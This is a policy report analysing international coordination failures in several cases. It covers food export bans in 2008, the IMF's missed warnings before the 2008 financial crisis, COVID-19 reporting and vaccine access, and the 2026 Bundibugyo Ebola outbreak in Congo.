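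Later research supports the first of these figures. *Food Trade Policy and Food Price Volatility* (Martin, Mamun and Minot, 2024) used decades of price data to estimate how 29 economies respond to changes in the world price of each grain. On average, they passed on 53% of a change to domestic prices within a year for both rice and wheat, which gives a multiplier of 1.9.

### How much of the price rise came from insulation

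To apply the model to 2005–2008, Martin and Anderson assumed that farmers could not increase supply in so short a time and that buyers in every country responded equally strongly to a change in their domestic price. Under these assumptions, the effect of insulation on the world price is the average fall in *T*, weighted by each country's consumption.

For rice, the average *T* fell 46 percent, from 1.33 in 2005 to 0.72 in 2008, while the world price rose 127 percent. Insulation raised the price by 46 percent and everything else raised it by 55 percent, which compound to 127 percent, so insulation accounts for about 45 percent of the rise. For wheat, *T* fell 28 percent and the price rose 114 percent, with insulation accounting for about 30 percent of the rise.

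Jensen and Anderson (2014), in *Grain Price Spikes and Beggar-thy-neighbor Policy Responses*, dropped both assumptions by using a model of the world economy in which farmers can grow more and buyers can switch between foods. For 2006–2008 they attribute just under a third of the rise in rice prices to changes in trade barriers, but only a fifteenth of the rise in wheat prices. They suspect that these estimates are too low, because their model makes people respond too quickly, and that the simpler method's estimates are too high. The two methods give fairly similar results for rice, but their results for wheat differ by a factor of four, so the simpler method's estimate of 30 percent for wheat is too uncertain to rely on.

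The two studies also share a weakness because they draw on the same database, which measures trade barriers by the gap between domestic and world prices. Childs and Kiawu report that Thailand did not restrict rice exports, yet by this measure its export tax roughly doubled, from 20 to 40 percent of the world price. Thai farm prices may simply have lagged behind world prices, and the method counts such a lag as policy. There may be an equally large error in the other direction, because both studies count panic buying among the other causes rather than as insulation, although importers bought ahead for the same reason that exporters closed their borders.

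### Did the governments protect their poor?

Governments had strong reasons to act. Many rice eaters in developing countries spent at least half their income on food. Riots broke out in Egypt, the Philippines, Bangladesh and much of West Africa, and Haiti's prime minister had to resign. Governments could not wait for a treaty, and the table above shows that if one country alone had kept its markets open, its people would have become poorer. Some advocates of insulation also argue that it shifts price rises to rich countries, which can bear them more easily.

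Anderson, Ivanic and Martin (2013), in *Food Price Spikes, Price Insulation, and Poverty*, tested this with household surveys from 30 developing countries, where about three-quarters of the world's poor live. They calculated how changes in the prices of rice, wheat, maize and edible oils affected the number of people living on less than $1.25 a day. Many poor people are farmers, so the calculation subtracts the food they sell from the food they buy.

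Anderson and colleagues estimate that insulation would have kept 82 million people out of poverty if it had not affected world prices. When they included its effect on world prices, they estimated that it increased the number of people in poverty by 8 million, with a standard error of 10 million, so the true effect could well be zero. They point out that a government would naturally look at the first figure, since the second requires a model and knowledge of what every other country is doing. A minister who compared domestic prices with world prices would have concluded that the policy was working, so part of the failure in 2008 was that governments did not see how insulation affected world prices.

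Poverty fell in 13 of the 30 countries as a result of everyone's insulation. China cut its domestic price of rice relative to the world price by 37 percent, but all countries' measures, including its own, had raised the world price by 52 percent, so Chinese rice was only about 5 percent cheaper than if no country had insulated. India and the Philippines insulated too little to offset the rise in the world price, and their people paid more for rice than if every country had left its barriers alone. Little of the cost could be shifted to rich countries, because they eat only about 3 percent of the world's rice. Jensen and Anderson estimate that changes in trade barriers for rice cost importing countries $5.3 billion a year and brought exporters $2.3 billion.

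Anderson and colleagues would rather governments gave money directly to poor households. Cash helps those who need it without discouraging farmers or taking grain from neighbouring countries. It requires a working payment system, however, and they say only that such schemes could work now. They leave open what a poor country should have done in 2008.

More recent research suggests that insulation often fails to stabilize domestic prices. Martin and colleagues found that governments' usual responses to world prices cut the variance of domestic rice prices by an average of 56 percent, but that sudden domestic shocks raised it again to about that of world prices. Under an export ban, for instance, a poor local harvest raises the local price at once. Martin, Mamun and Minot (2025), in *Implications of food trade policy for domestic and international food price volatility*, call insulation a negative-sum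 game that makes domestic prices less stable in almost all countries.

If that is right, most governments could help themselves by insulating less, even if no one else did, and the stadium comparison makes insulating look more sensible than it is. But this research treats whatever its statistical model cannot explain as a "shock", which may include errors in the price data. And a minister facing riots cares more about this month's price of rice than about its variance over several decades.

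### Better information, but few new rules

In 2011 the agriculture ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, set up the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS). It publishes estimates of harvests, stocks and trade for wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, and its Rapid Response Forum brings together officials from the main trading countries when markets look dangerous. AMIS should help limit panic buying, since the 2008 panic faded after little more than news about Japan's rice, but it does much less to prevent export bans. India kept its ban through late 2008 despite a record crop and government rice stocks well above its own target. Even when a country knows the harvest is good, it can still keep food prices lower at home by shielding its market from world prices.

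Export restrictions have affected less of the world's food since then. In *Trade policy and food price volatility*, Martin, Mamun and colleagues estimate that restrictions covered more than 15 percent of internationally traded staple-food calories in 2007–08, up to 7.5 percent in the first months of COVID-19, and between 7 and 12 percent for much of 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The shocks were different, so AMIS may not be the reason for the decline. India restricted exports of rice, wheat and sugar again in 2022 and 2023, and some governments limited exports during the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026.

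The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) allow most of these measures. They generally forbid export bans, but make an exception for temporary ones against critical food shortages. Many countries have never accepted a ceiling on their export taxes. The WTO sets only maximum rates for import tariffs, so a government may cut its tariff whenever prices rise. In 2022 members agreed not to restrict exports of food that the UN's World Food Programme buys for humanitarian aid, but this protects only a small part of the trade.

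Some governments had proposed limits on export restrictions well before the crisis. In 2000, Japan proposed that countries replace the restrictions with taxes and accept ceilings on those taxes. In 2001, Jordan proposed banning the restrictions and holding all export taxes at zero. WTO members therefore knew of the danger and a possible remedy six years before India closed its borders, so the lack of a rule was a failure to act. According to Jensen and Anderson, several food exporters opposed adding such limits to the trade talks, led by Argentina, which taxed its own farm exports heavily. But Anderson and colleagues note that other exporters, the United States and the Cairns Group (a coalition of farm exporters), had made their own proposals for limits in 2000. By 2014, Jensen and Anderson wrote, exporters that kept their markets open were not pushing for such rules. They found this unsurprising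 because these countries earn more when their competitors restrict sales.

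## The 2008 financial crisis: why supervisors and the IMF missed it

Before the banking crisis of 2008, no authority had a full picture of how far trouble with American mortgages could spread, whereas governments had announced their export bans during the rice crisis and anyone could follow them in the news. Supervisors monitored their own banks, and statisticians collected data within their own borders. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy for its member governments, was supposed to combine this information. The IMF's own Independent Evaluation Office concluded in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) that the Fund had given few clear warnings.

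### How American mortgages became a European dollar problem

US house prices peaked in mid-2006. Lenders had made many subprime loans (mortgages to people with weak credit records), which banks had bundled into bonds and sold around the world. By mid-2007, defaults were bringing down mortgage companies and hedge funds in the United States and Europe. In August, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three of its funds, and the European Central Bank put €95 billion into the money markets.

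European banks had a second problem besides losses on the bonds. McGuire and von Peter (2009), in *The US dollar shortage in global banking and the international policy response*, explain it with the choices of a bank that wants to buy dollar assets. A German bank can borrow dollars, or it can use a currency swap, in which it hands over euros for dollars today and promises to reverse the exchange later at a fixed rate. Either way it avoids losses from exchange-rate movements, but it has to deliver dollars on a set date. If that date comes in three months and the bank means to keep the bonds for years, it must find new dollars every three months. Its funding gap is

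long-term dollar assets − long-term dollar funding.

McGuire and von Peter of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) estimated that European banks needed at least $1.0–1.2 trillion of short-term dollar funding in mid-2007. The BIS serves central banks and collects data on international lending. Its data did not record when loans fell due, so McGuire and von Peter based their estimate on the assumption that banks lend to each other for shorter periods than they lend to everyone else.

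The crisis then widened the gap, because lenders would lend dollars only for shorter periods and banks had to hold their bonds for longer when few people would buy them. In September 2008 the US investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and savers rushed to withdraw from money market funds, which had been lending dollars to banks. A central bank can usually rescue its banks by creating money, but the European Central Bank cannot create dollars.

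| Who was watching | What they could see | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's own supervisor | That bank's dollar assets, debts and due dates | Whether other banks relied on the same lenders |
| National statisticians | Business done by bank offices in their country | The same banks' offices abroad |
| BIS | Dollar assets and debts of whole national banking systems | Due dates, and positions of individual banks |
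| IMF | Members' economies and world markets | Confidential data on banks in the large financial centres |

If a German bank's London office bought American bonds, the bonds appeared in Britain's statistics. The BIS could add up the figures for all the offices of each country's banks, going back to 1999, but McGuire and von Peter published their estimate only in 2009. This was a failure to see the problem, although somebody could have made a rough estimate earlier from existing data.

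American mortgages were only part of the cause. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Wagner 2010), a background paper for the evaluation of the same name, points out that several countries had larger housing booms than the United States and that some European banks had borrowed more heavily than American ones. Some of these European banks collapsed before the American crisis had fully taken hold.

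### What the IMF told its members

The IMF warns governments through two twice-yearly global reports, one on the economy and one on financial markets, and through regular reviews of each member country. From 2004 to 2007, the financial report named many of the dangers that later materialised, including complex bonds and investors' complacency. But it described them in general terms, without estimating the possible losses, and added reassurances. The IMF's public statements mostly followed the more optimistic economic report, which in April 2007 still forecast strong growth and said that risks had declined.

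IMF staff were even more optimistic in their country reviews. In 2007 they wrote of the United States that "core commercial and investment banks are in a sound financial position". A 2006 assessment called Britain's banking system "one of the strongest among advanced economies". Staff urged other countries to follow these two, and told Germany and Canada that their banks earned too little. The IMF also wanted both countries to loosen restrictions, some of which later helped protect them.

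The IMF often gave smaller and poorer countries plainer advice. Since 2001 it had run a regular exercise to find emerging economies at risk of a crisis, and in September 2007 it identified every one that later asked for an IMF programme. The exercise did not cover rich countries, and some senior staff told the evaluators that it would have been awkward to inform those governments that they were on the list.

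Iceland was among the exempt countries. Its banks grew from about 100 percent of national income in 2003 to almost 1,000 percent, and a member of the IMF's board said the country was functioning like a hedge fund. In its 2007 review, the IMF called Iceland's prospects "enviable". In August 2008, shortly before the banks collapsed, the IMF issued two reports on Iceland, one fairly reassuring and the other alarming.

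### Groupthink, separate departments and self-censorship

The evaluators put much of the blame on groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group not to question its own premises. IMF economists mostly believed that markets would discipline banks and that rich countries were unlikely to have financial crises. Their main economic model contained only a rudimentary financial sector. They also deferred to the central banks of large countries, which had more data and many excellent economists.

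Information spread poorly within the IMF. In a survey, almost half of the respondents in the departments that review countries said they seldom or never used the IMF's own financial report. Departments commented on each other's drafts too late to change much. In 2006, a team of IMF financial experts outlined how a systemic crisis might unfold, as background for talks on trade imbalances, but nobody followed up on it.

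It is harder to judge how much pressure from powerful members mattered. Staff reported no open pressure from the United States, though some other large rich countries pushed them to soften criticism. More often, staff censored themselves. One told the evaluators that "you're owned by these governments", and several senior staff thought that strong dissent could ruin a career. A few governments had asked the IMF to replace staff members, and these cases were well known. Apart perhaps from self-censorship, the evaluators did not consider politics a major factor. Their evidence comes largely from interviews after the crisis, when staff may have been more comfortable blaming fear than admitting they had misjudged the risks.

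They also rejected lack of data as a main reason for missing the crisis. In April 2008 the IMF estimated that financial losses could reach $1 trillion, using only data it already had.

### How the early warnings fared

The IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, gave one of the best-known warnings in August 2005, at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole. He argued that new financial products and bankers' pay encouraged risk-taking, and that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. He called for preparation against a "low probability but highly costly downturn". The IMF put the speech on its website, and Rajan repeated the argument elsewhere, but it changed neither the IMF's work programme nor its main reports. The most common explanation the evaluators heard was that staff had thought such a crisis improbable. Some blamed a turf war over who should speak about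 finance.

In 2002, Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), urged central banks to take account of credit growth and asset prices when setting interest rates. Borio repeated the advice in 2003 with his BIS colleague William White. IMF staff later acknowledged in their account of the crisis that central banks had largely continued to focus on inflation and economic activity. IMF reports rarely mentioned outside analysts who saw danger in financial markets.

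The evaluators compiled their list of early warners after the crisis, so it leaves out those who predicted something else, including the IMF itself. For years the IMF warned loudly that foreigners might abandon the dollar and that US interest rates would jump. When the crisis came, investors moved into the dollar and interest rates fell. Rajan's warning holds up much better because he described how the crisis would unfold, though he could not say when. In 2009 the IMF extended its exercise for identifying vulnerable countries to rich ones and tried it on data from 2006. The exercise flagged the United States, Britain and Iceland, but its designers already knew which countries had run into trouble.

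People inside the IMF had identified the main dangers, and its failure was mainly that it didn't pass their warnings on. A clearer message might still have achieved little. The US government refused repeated requests for a full IMF assessment of its financial sector from 2004 to 2007, and senior officials in some rich countries dismissed the $1 trillion estimate as alarmist even after the crisis had begun.

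### Why a well-connected banking system looked safe

In 2006 the IMF argued in its financial report that new financial products had made the system "more resilient" by spreading risk. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008) uses a simple model to show how spreading risk can make cascades of failures rarer, which supports the IMF's argument, but also much larger.

Take a bank with assets of 100, of which it has lent 20 to other banks in equal amounts. Its capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, is 4. If a borrower defaults, the bank loses the whole loan. A bank that has lent to *j* others therefore fails after a single default if

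20 / *j* > 4, or *j* < 5.

With exactly five borrowers, one default uses up all its capital.

| Number of banks it has lent to | Loss from one default | Defaults needed to bring it down |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 3 |

A cascade can spread through a large network if each failed bank brings down more than one other on average. It cannot spread far if the banks have very few links. If banks lend at random to an average of three others, the formula gives an average of about 1.9 further failures caused by the first, so the cascade can grow. If they lend to an average of ten, the first failure causes only about 0.1 more on average, because hardly any bank has fewer than five borrowers.

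More links also give each failure more ways to spread. If several banks fail in a dense network, the survivors have probably lent to more than one of them. A bank with eight borrowers survives the first default but fails at the second, causing losses at all the banks that lent to it.

Gai and Kapadia simulated networks of 1,000 banks linked by loans to one another. For each average number of links per bank, they drew 1,000 random networks and, in each, wiped out all of one bank's assets except its loans to other banks. They counted a crisis when more than 5 percent of the banks failed. Crises were most common when banks averaged three or four links, occurring in about 80 percent of draws. At any average above eight, at most five of the 1,000 draws produced a crisis, but every bank failed in each of those crises.

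A supervisor of such a system could see hundreds of shocks die out and reasonably conclude that it was safe. In the 2010 version of their paper, Gai and Kapadia wrote that the system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 should not have reassured anyone. A recession that reduces every bank's capital also makes the network much more dangerous. If capital falls from 4 to 2, one default can cause banks with up to nine borrowers to fail.

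Real banks differ from the banks in these models in size and in how they choose partners. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025), a review of this research, reports that networks are more stable when banks with many links deal mostly with banks that have few. Gai and Kapadia also cite studies of actual lending that found limited scope for contagion in the United States and Britain and somewhat more in Germany and the Netherlands.

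A bigger difference is that banks in the model fail only because somebody defaults on them. European banks ran short of dollars because lenders refused to renew their loans, which can happen before anyone defaults. When Gai and Kapadia added forced sales that push down asset prices, cascades became larger, but even these sales begin only after a bank has failed. So the model explains why spreading risk made the financial system look safer than it was, but it leaves out much of what happened in 2007 and 2008.

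### When it pays not to look

Supervisors may miss a danger because they cannot see it. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) examines why people ignore danger signs that they can see, and why whole organisations do so together.

In his model, people care about what eventually happens to them, but they also feel hope and dread while they wait. Someone who ignores bad news can keep hoping but makes worse decisions. The appeal of ignoring bad news depends on what colleagues do.

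Suppose that everyone in a bank's mortgage business has seen bad news. Each can face it and stop investing, or deny it and invest at a cost of 1. If everyone invests, each person eventually gains 10 in a good market and loses 10 in a bad one. A fifth of that result depends on the person's own decision and four-fifths on the colleagues'. While waiting, people feel a quarter of whatever gain or loss they expect. The market is in fact bad, so one person's total comes to:

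| | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| This person faces it | 0 | −10 |
| This person denies it | −0.5 | −8.5 |

If colleagues stop investing, denial brings 2.5 of hope but costs 1 to invest and 2 in later losses, so it is slightly worse than honesty. If they keep investing, a realist will lose 8 because of them and suffers 2 of dread in the meantime. Denial adds the same costs as before but replaces that dread with hope, which makes it the better choice. (The example simplifies Bénabou's equations by assuming that people in denial believe the market is certainly good.)

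This makes denial a coordination game. It is stable for everyone to face the news or for everyone to ignore it, but each person is 8.5 worse off if everyone ignores it. When colleagues' optimism helps, as when an overconfident team works harder on a worthwhile project, the truth is less painful, so denial by some tends to make others less likely to deny it. Bénabou finds that workers adopt their managers' beliefs when managers' decisions affect workers more than workers' decisions affect managers.

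Something similar can happen in a housing market. Each investor who keeps building pushes the eventual price lower, which increases the losses other owners would have to admit if they faced the facts. That gives them more reason to keep believing in the boom.

Bénabou cites evidence that insiders in 2008 believed their own optimistic claims. One study found that managers who worked on mortgage bonds were more likely than property lawyers or analysts of non-housing companies to buy a house at the peak of the market. Another found that banks had kept large amounts of these bonds. Their analysts understood fairly well what falling house prices would do to the bonds, but thought such a fall very unlikely. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that bankers knowingly sold bad bonds and left others with the losses. They show that insiders shared an optimism, but not that one person's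 denial caused another's. Bénabou notes that nobody had yet formally studied such motivated thinking across a whole firm or market.

The model fits bankers better than IMF economists, whose savings did not depend on mortgage bonds in the same way. Deference and career worries seem enough to explain why the economists missed the crisis.

### Did international institutions work once the crisis began?

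In *The System Worked*, Drezner (2014) concedes many of the failures before 2008. He mentions that the IMF suppressed discussion of financial mismanagement in the euro area, and that the Basel II international bank rules arguably made the banking crises worse. But he thinks critics overlook how well governments and institutions cooperated afterwards.

Drezner compares the 2008 crisis with the Great Depression. In the first year, industrial output and trade fell faster than after the 1929 crash. Four years after the 2008 crisis began, world industrial output was 10 percent higher than at the start, whereas four years after the 1929 crash it was only two-thirds of its earlier level. The world economy shrank by 0.6 percent in 2009 and grew by 5.2 percent in 2010. It had shrunk by about 3 percent in 1930 and about 4 percent in each of the next two years. Drezner attributes much of the better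 outcome to governments keeping trade open.

Central bank swap lines are good evidence for his side. In December 2007 the US Federal Reserve agreed to exchange dollars for euros and Swiss francs with the European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank, which could then lend the dollars to their own banks. The Federal Reserve enlarged the arrangement in 2008, and central banks built it into a global network. The swap lines addressed the problem McGuire and von Peter describe, since only the Federal Reserve could supply dollars without limit.

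The emergency dollars are weaker evidence about international institutions. They are close to what this report's first section calls a best-shot good, because the United States could provide them without waiting for other countries. It also had a selfish reason to do so, since European banks that ran out of dollars would have had to sell American bonds in a falling market. Drezner accepts that it is hard to show what governments would have done without international bodies. He therefore checks whether these bodies gave rising countries more influence, which simple self-interest would not have led the established powers to do.

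The swap lines also left banks dependent on dollar borrowing. Central banks had to reopen temporary lines in May 2010, when European banks still relied heavily on short-term dollar borrowing (Fender and McGuire, *European banks' US dollar funding pressures*, 2010). According to Aldasoro, Ehlers and colleagues, banks from outside the United States owed $13 trillion in dollars at the end of 2019, about as much as just before the crisis. European banks had cut back, but banks from Canada, Japan, China and elsewhere had taken their place. In the market turmoil of March 2020, strains eased for banks from places with standing swap lines (*US dollar funding markets during the Covid-19 crisis*, 2020), so a bank's safety depended partly on whether its country had a swap line with the Federal Reserve.

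In *Global Governance and Systemic Risk in the 21st Century* (January 2010), Goldin and Vogel judged the response to the crisis inadequate. They thought the rescues would stop the immediate collapse, but objected that the largest banks had absorbed their rivals and could now count even more on a bailout. Under the proposed changes to bank rules, supervisors would still assess each bank separately, and banks could still use their own models to measure risk.

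Regulators had allowed standards to slip because each government wanted the jobs and tax revenue that banks brought, and a bank could threaten to move somewhere more lenient. A country that relaxed its rules kept the gains but shared the added risk with other countries. This is another example of the share model, and it gave governments a reason not to welcome bad news about their banks.

Drezner mostly answers a different question from Goldin and Vogel. A fast recovery shows that governments could contain a crisis once they were all losing money, but not that they would prevent the next one. Goldin and Vogel also wrote before most of the reforms had taken shape, so their verdict on them was partly a prediction.

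Goldin and Vogel criticized the Financial Stability Board, among others. The G20 created it in 2009 from the Financial Stability Forum, which had shared responsibility for overseeing world finance since the Asian crisis of the late 1990s. They considered the change little more than a new name. The Board had few staff, no inspectors and no power to punish countries that ignored it. It could help identify dangers and pass on warnings (in 2026 it issued one about AI), but acting on them was still up to national governments.

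Stress tests had a similar weakness. A stress test estimates whether banks would survive an imagined shock, such as a deep recession. Before the crisis, the IMF's tests usually covered only the initial shock and left out what happens when one bank's failure hurts others, or when lenders stop renewing loans. In August 2008 the IMF cited stress tests as evidence that Iceland's banks were resilient. Some officials and staff later thought the tests had encouraged complacency because nobody had spelled out these limits.

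The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office recommended stress tests with more severe hypothetical shocks, better methods for analyzing contagion and funding crises, and frank statements of what the tests leave out. In September 2010, the IMF's board had already made regular stability assessments compulsory for the 25 most important financial sectors. The United States, which had declined an assessment before the crisis, could no longer do so, but it could still ignore the advice.

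## Disease outbreaks from COVID-19 to the Ebola emergency of 2026

The IMF failed to pass on what its own staff knew, and it faced few consequences. With a new disease, the first warning usually has to come from the country where the outbreak starts, and that country may suffer for giving it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days dozens of governments had restricted travel, mostly from southern Africa. In 2026, an Ebola virus spread in the Democratic Republic of Congo for about three months before anyone identified it.

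### Finding an outbreak and reporting it

Outbreak detection is largely a weakest-link good. If a clinic misses a new virus, travellers can carry it abroad before doctors elsewhere know to look for it. A better laboratory in Atlanta does not help if nobody takes a blood sample in eastern Congo. Neighbouring countries can make up for some of this weakness, but only once the virus has reached them.

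The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, took their present form in 2005, after China had concealed SARS. A government must assess an urgent health event within 48 hours. If the event might be an international emergency, it must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of that assessment. WHO may also ask a government to confirm news reports. Its director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" and advise other countries on travel and trade. Those countries may impose stricter measures than WHO advises if they have scientific grounds and explain them to WHO. The regulations set no penalty for reporting late or for closing a border without good reason.

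### When does it pay to report?

Suppose officials find a cluster of unexplained deaths. It may be the start of a serious outbreak, with probability π, or it may die out unnoticed. An early report brings foreign help worth *H* to the country if the outbreak is serious. It also brings travel and trade restrictions that cost *T*. If the outbreak is serious, the news will get out eventually and the restrictions will follow anyway, so an early report adds to the country's losses only if the cluster would have died out. The government therefore gains from reporting early only if

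π × *H* > (1 − π) × *T*.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one in four chance the outbreak is serious, that help would be worth $800 million, and that restrictions would cost $400 million.

| | Expected help | Expected extra loss | Net gain from reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $200 million | $300 million | −$100 million |
| Restrictions cost half as much | $200 million | $150 million | +$50 million |
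| Help is worth twice as much | $400 million | $300 million | +$100 million |
| Officials wait until the odds are even | $400 million | $200 million | +$200 million |

In the starting case, the government waits to report until it thinks the chance of a serious outbreak is above one in three. If early warning of a serious outbreak would also save other countries $20 billion, reporting would benefit the world as a whole whenever that chance is above about 2 percent. When a doctor sees the first few puzzling deaths, the chance is probably between those two figures.

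The example leaves out the anger a government faces if others catch it hiding an outbreak, which gives it a reason to report. It also treats the government as a single decision-maker, but a local official who raises a false alarm may lose their job even if raising it was in the country's interest.

Omicron shows that the cost *T* is real. South African scientists reported the variant on 24 November 2021, and Britain announced a flight ban the next day. By 28 November, WHO had counted 56 countries with new travel measures. South Africa's foreign ministry compared the bans to punishing the country for its advanced genetic sequencing. Dutch researchers then found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. Britain lifted its restrictions on southern Africa in mid-December because the variant was already spreading at home.

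But South Africa did report, even though it knew other countries had banned its travellers before. There is much less direct evidence that bans make governments hide outbreaks, partly because successful concealment leaves no record.

### COVID-19: early warnings and a lost month

Several groups had warned of a pandemic in the months before COVID-19. In *A World at Risk* (September 2019), the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank had set up, wrote that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 percent of the world economy. The next month, the Global Health Security Index gave 195 countries an average score of about 40 out of 100 for preparedness. It ranked the United States first and Britain second, but both later had COVID-19 death rates that were high for rich countries. The low average score correctly reflected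 how unprepared the world was, but the ranking was a poor guide to which countries would cope.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's member states had asked for, reviewed what happened in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021). It counted at least 11 high-level panels and commissions since the 2009 influenza pandemic that had recommended better preparation, in 16 reports. Governments had left most of the recommendations undone. The panel then reconstructed the first weeks:

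| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health authorities send hospitals urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause |
| 31 December | WHO learns of the notices from public sources |
| 1–3 January 2020 | WHO asks China for information; China reports 44 cases |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
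| 22–23 January | WHO's emergency committee meets and cannot agree |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency |
| 11 March | WHO describes the outbreak as a pandemic |

The panel thought WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January. Information moved too slowly that month from Wuhan to Beijing and from there to Geneva. By February every health ministry had the warning, yet most governments waited to see what would happen. The panel judged this more harshly, calling February a lost month.

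The governments that waited in 2020 had the 2009 influenza pandemic in mind. After WHO declared that pandemic, it turned out fairly mild, and several European countries had bought large amounts of vaccine that they did not use. Most of the governments that moved fastest in 2020, such as South Korea's, had already dealt with SARS or a related disease, MERS.

Preparation would have cost far less than the pandemic. The panel proposed a fund of $5–10 billion a year and cited an estimate that the pandemic would cost the world $22 trillion in lost output by 2025. At $10 billion a year, a century of preparation would cost $1 trillion. Ignoring interest, the world would come out ahead if that spending reduced the damage from one such pandemic by 5 percent. A country that bore a twentieth of the damage and paid for all the preparation itself would come out ahead only if the preparation prevented about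 nine-tenths of the damage.

### Who got the vaccines

Governments ordered vaccines long before they knew which ones would work. By mid-November 2020, they had reserved about 7.5 billion doses. *Reserving coronavirus disease 2019 vaccines for global access* (So and Woo, 2020) found that 51 percent of those doses would go to high-income countries, which had 14 percent of the world's people.

Poorer countries relied heavily on COVAX, a joint purchasing scheme that WHO helped run. COVAX relied on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker. India stopped most vaccine exports in the spring of 2021, as infections surged in its own cities, and did not resume deliveries to COVAX until late November. The European Union and the United States also controlled exports of vaccines or the materials for making them. COVAX had hoped to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered fewer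 than half that number.

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* that vaccines would have prevented 45 percent more deaths in low-income countries if every one of those countries had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20 percent of its people by the end of 2021. The percentage is rough because it comes from a model and covers places with poor death records. It also assumes that health services could have given the extra doses in time.

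### What voters reward

The share model cannot explain why governments neglect disasters that fall almost entirely on their own citizens. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared county results in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with natural disasters and federal spending in the same counties. They separated spending on relief after a disaster from spending on preparedness before one.

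Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but gave it no measurable credit for preparedness, though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent roughly $3 billion a year on relief and $200 million on preparedness.

The United States bore nearly all of the damage itself, so under the share model it had good reason to spend far more on preparedness. If politicians respond to the votes Healy and Malhotra measured, they have a reason to underprepare even without cross-border spillovers. A treaty that only shares costs between countries would not remove that reason.

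Preparedness budgets were so small that the study could easily have missed a modest effect on votes. Voters may also lack information more than foresight, because a relief cheque is easier to notice than a reinforced culvert. The $15 figure comes from disasters such as floods and storms in one country, so it cannot be used to estimate the return on disease surveillance.

### The Ebola emergency of 2026

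On 15 May 2026, Congo and Uganda each declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola that has no approved vaccine or treatment. By 2 December, Congo had confirmed 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Kenya and Nigeria also had cases, but WHO reported in mid-November that both had begun the 42-day countdown to declaring their outbreaks over.

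The virus had probably been spreading since February. Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026), in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, simulated outbreaks that each began with one infected person. They kept the 500 that matched an assumed number of deaths by 24 May and had a first death by 24 April. If 50 people had died by 24 May, the median date of the first infection was 19 February, about 12 weeks before the declaration. If 200 had died, it was 29 January, or 15 weeks before. In August, WHO officials said that genetic sequencing also pointed to February (ABC News, *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*, 2026).

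The outbreak was missed at first because health workers mistook early cases for malaria and typhoid, and field tests for the more common Zaire type of Ebola came back negative. But a Red Cross report described widespread fear near the mining town of Mongbwalu since 30 March, after a series of deaths with fever and bleeding, according to allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026). The report is dated 16 May, the day after the declaration. WHO heard of an unknown deadly illness in the area only on 5 May.

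Nobody has shown that the deaths in March were caused by Ebola, and such signs look clearer in hindsight. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* describes four earlier clusters of haemorrhagic fever in the region that an open-access monitoring network detected. Their causes are still unresolved, so they could be missed Ebola cases or other diseases that would have been false alarms for a surveillance team.

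Concealment by the national government seems to have played little part in the delay. WHO thanked both countries for their "frankness" when it declared an international emergency on 17 May, in *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). In the example above, officials already know about a cluster when they decide whether to report it, but most of the delay in Congo came before officials knew.

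Some of the people who might have reported the Ebola outbreak had lost their funding. The United States had long paid to train health workers, watch for unusual deaths and move samples to laboratories in Congo, but it then dismantled its aid agency, USAID. US humanitarian funding for Congo fell from over $900 million in 2024 to $179 million in the first year of the second Trump administration, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak* (2026). The International Rescue Committee, an aid group, cut its work in Ituri, the province where the outbreak began, from five health zones to two. Samples from Ituri had to travel more than 600 miles to Kinshasa, and some arrived late or spoiled. A former USAID health director in Congo said the agency had once used humanitarian money to get a plane for such samples.

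The State Department denies that the changes harmed its ability to respond to Ebola, but that denial barely addresses whether anyone was monitoring for outbreaks in March. ISGlobal, a health research institute in Barcelona, overstates the effect of the cuts when it presents the outbreak as the "documented consequence" of withdrawn aid. Fighting in Ituri and the unsuitable tests would have slowed detection even without the cuts. The West African Ebola epidemic also went unrecognised for about three months, from December 2013 to March 2014. The cuts probably lengthened the delay in 2026, but no one has worked out by how much.

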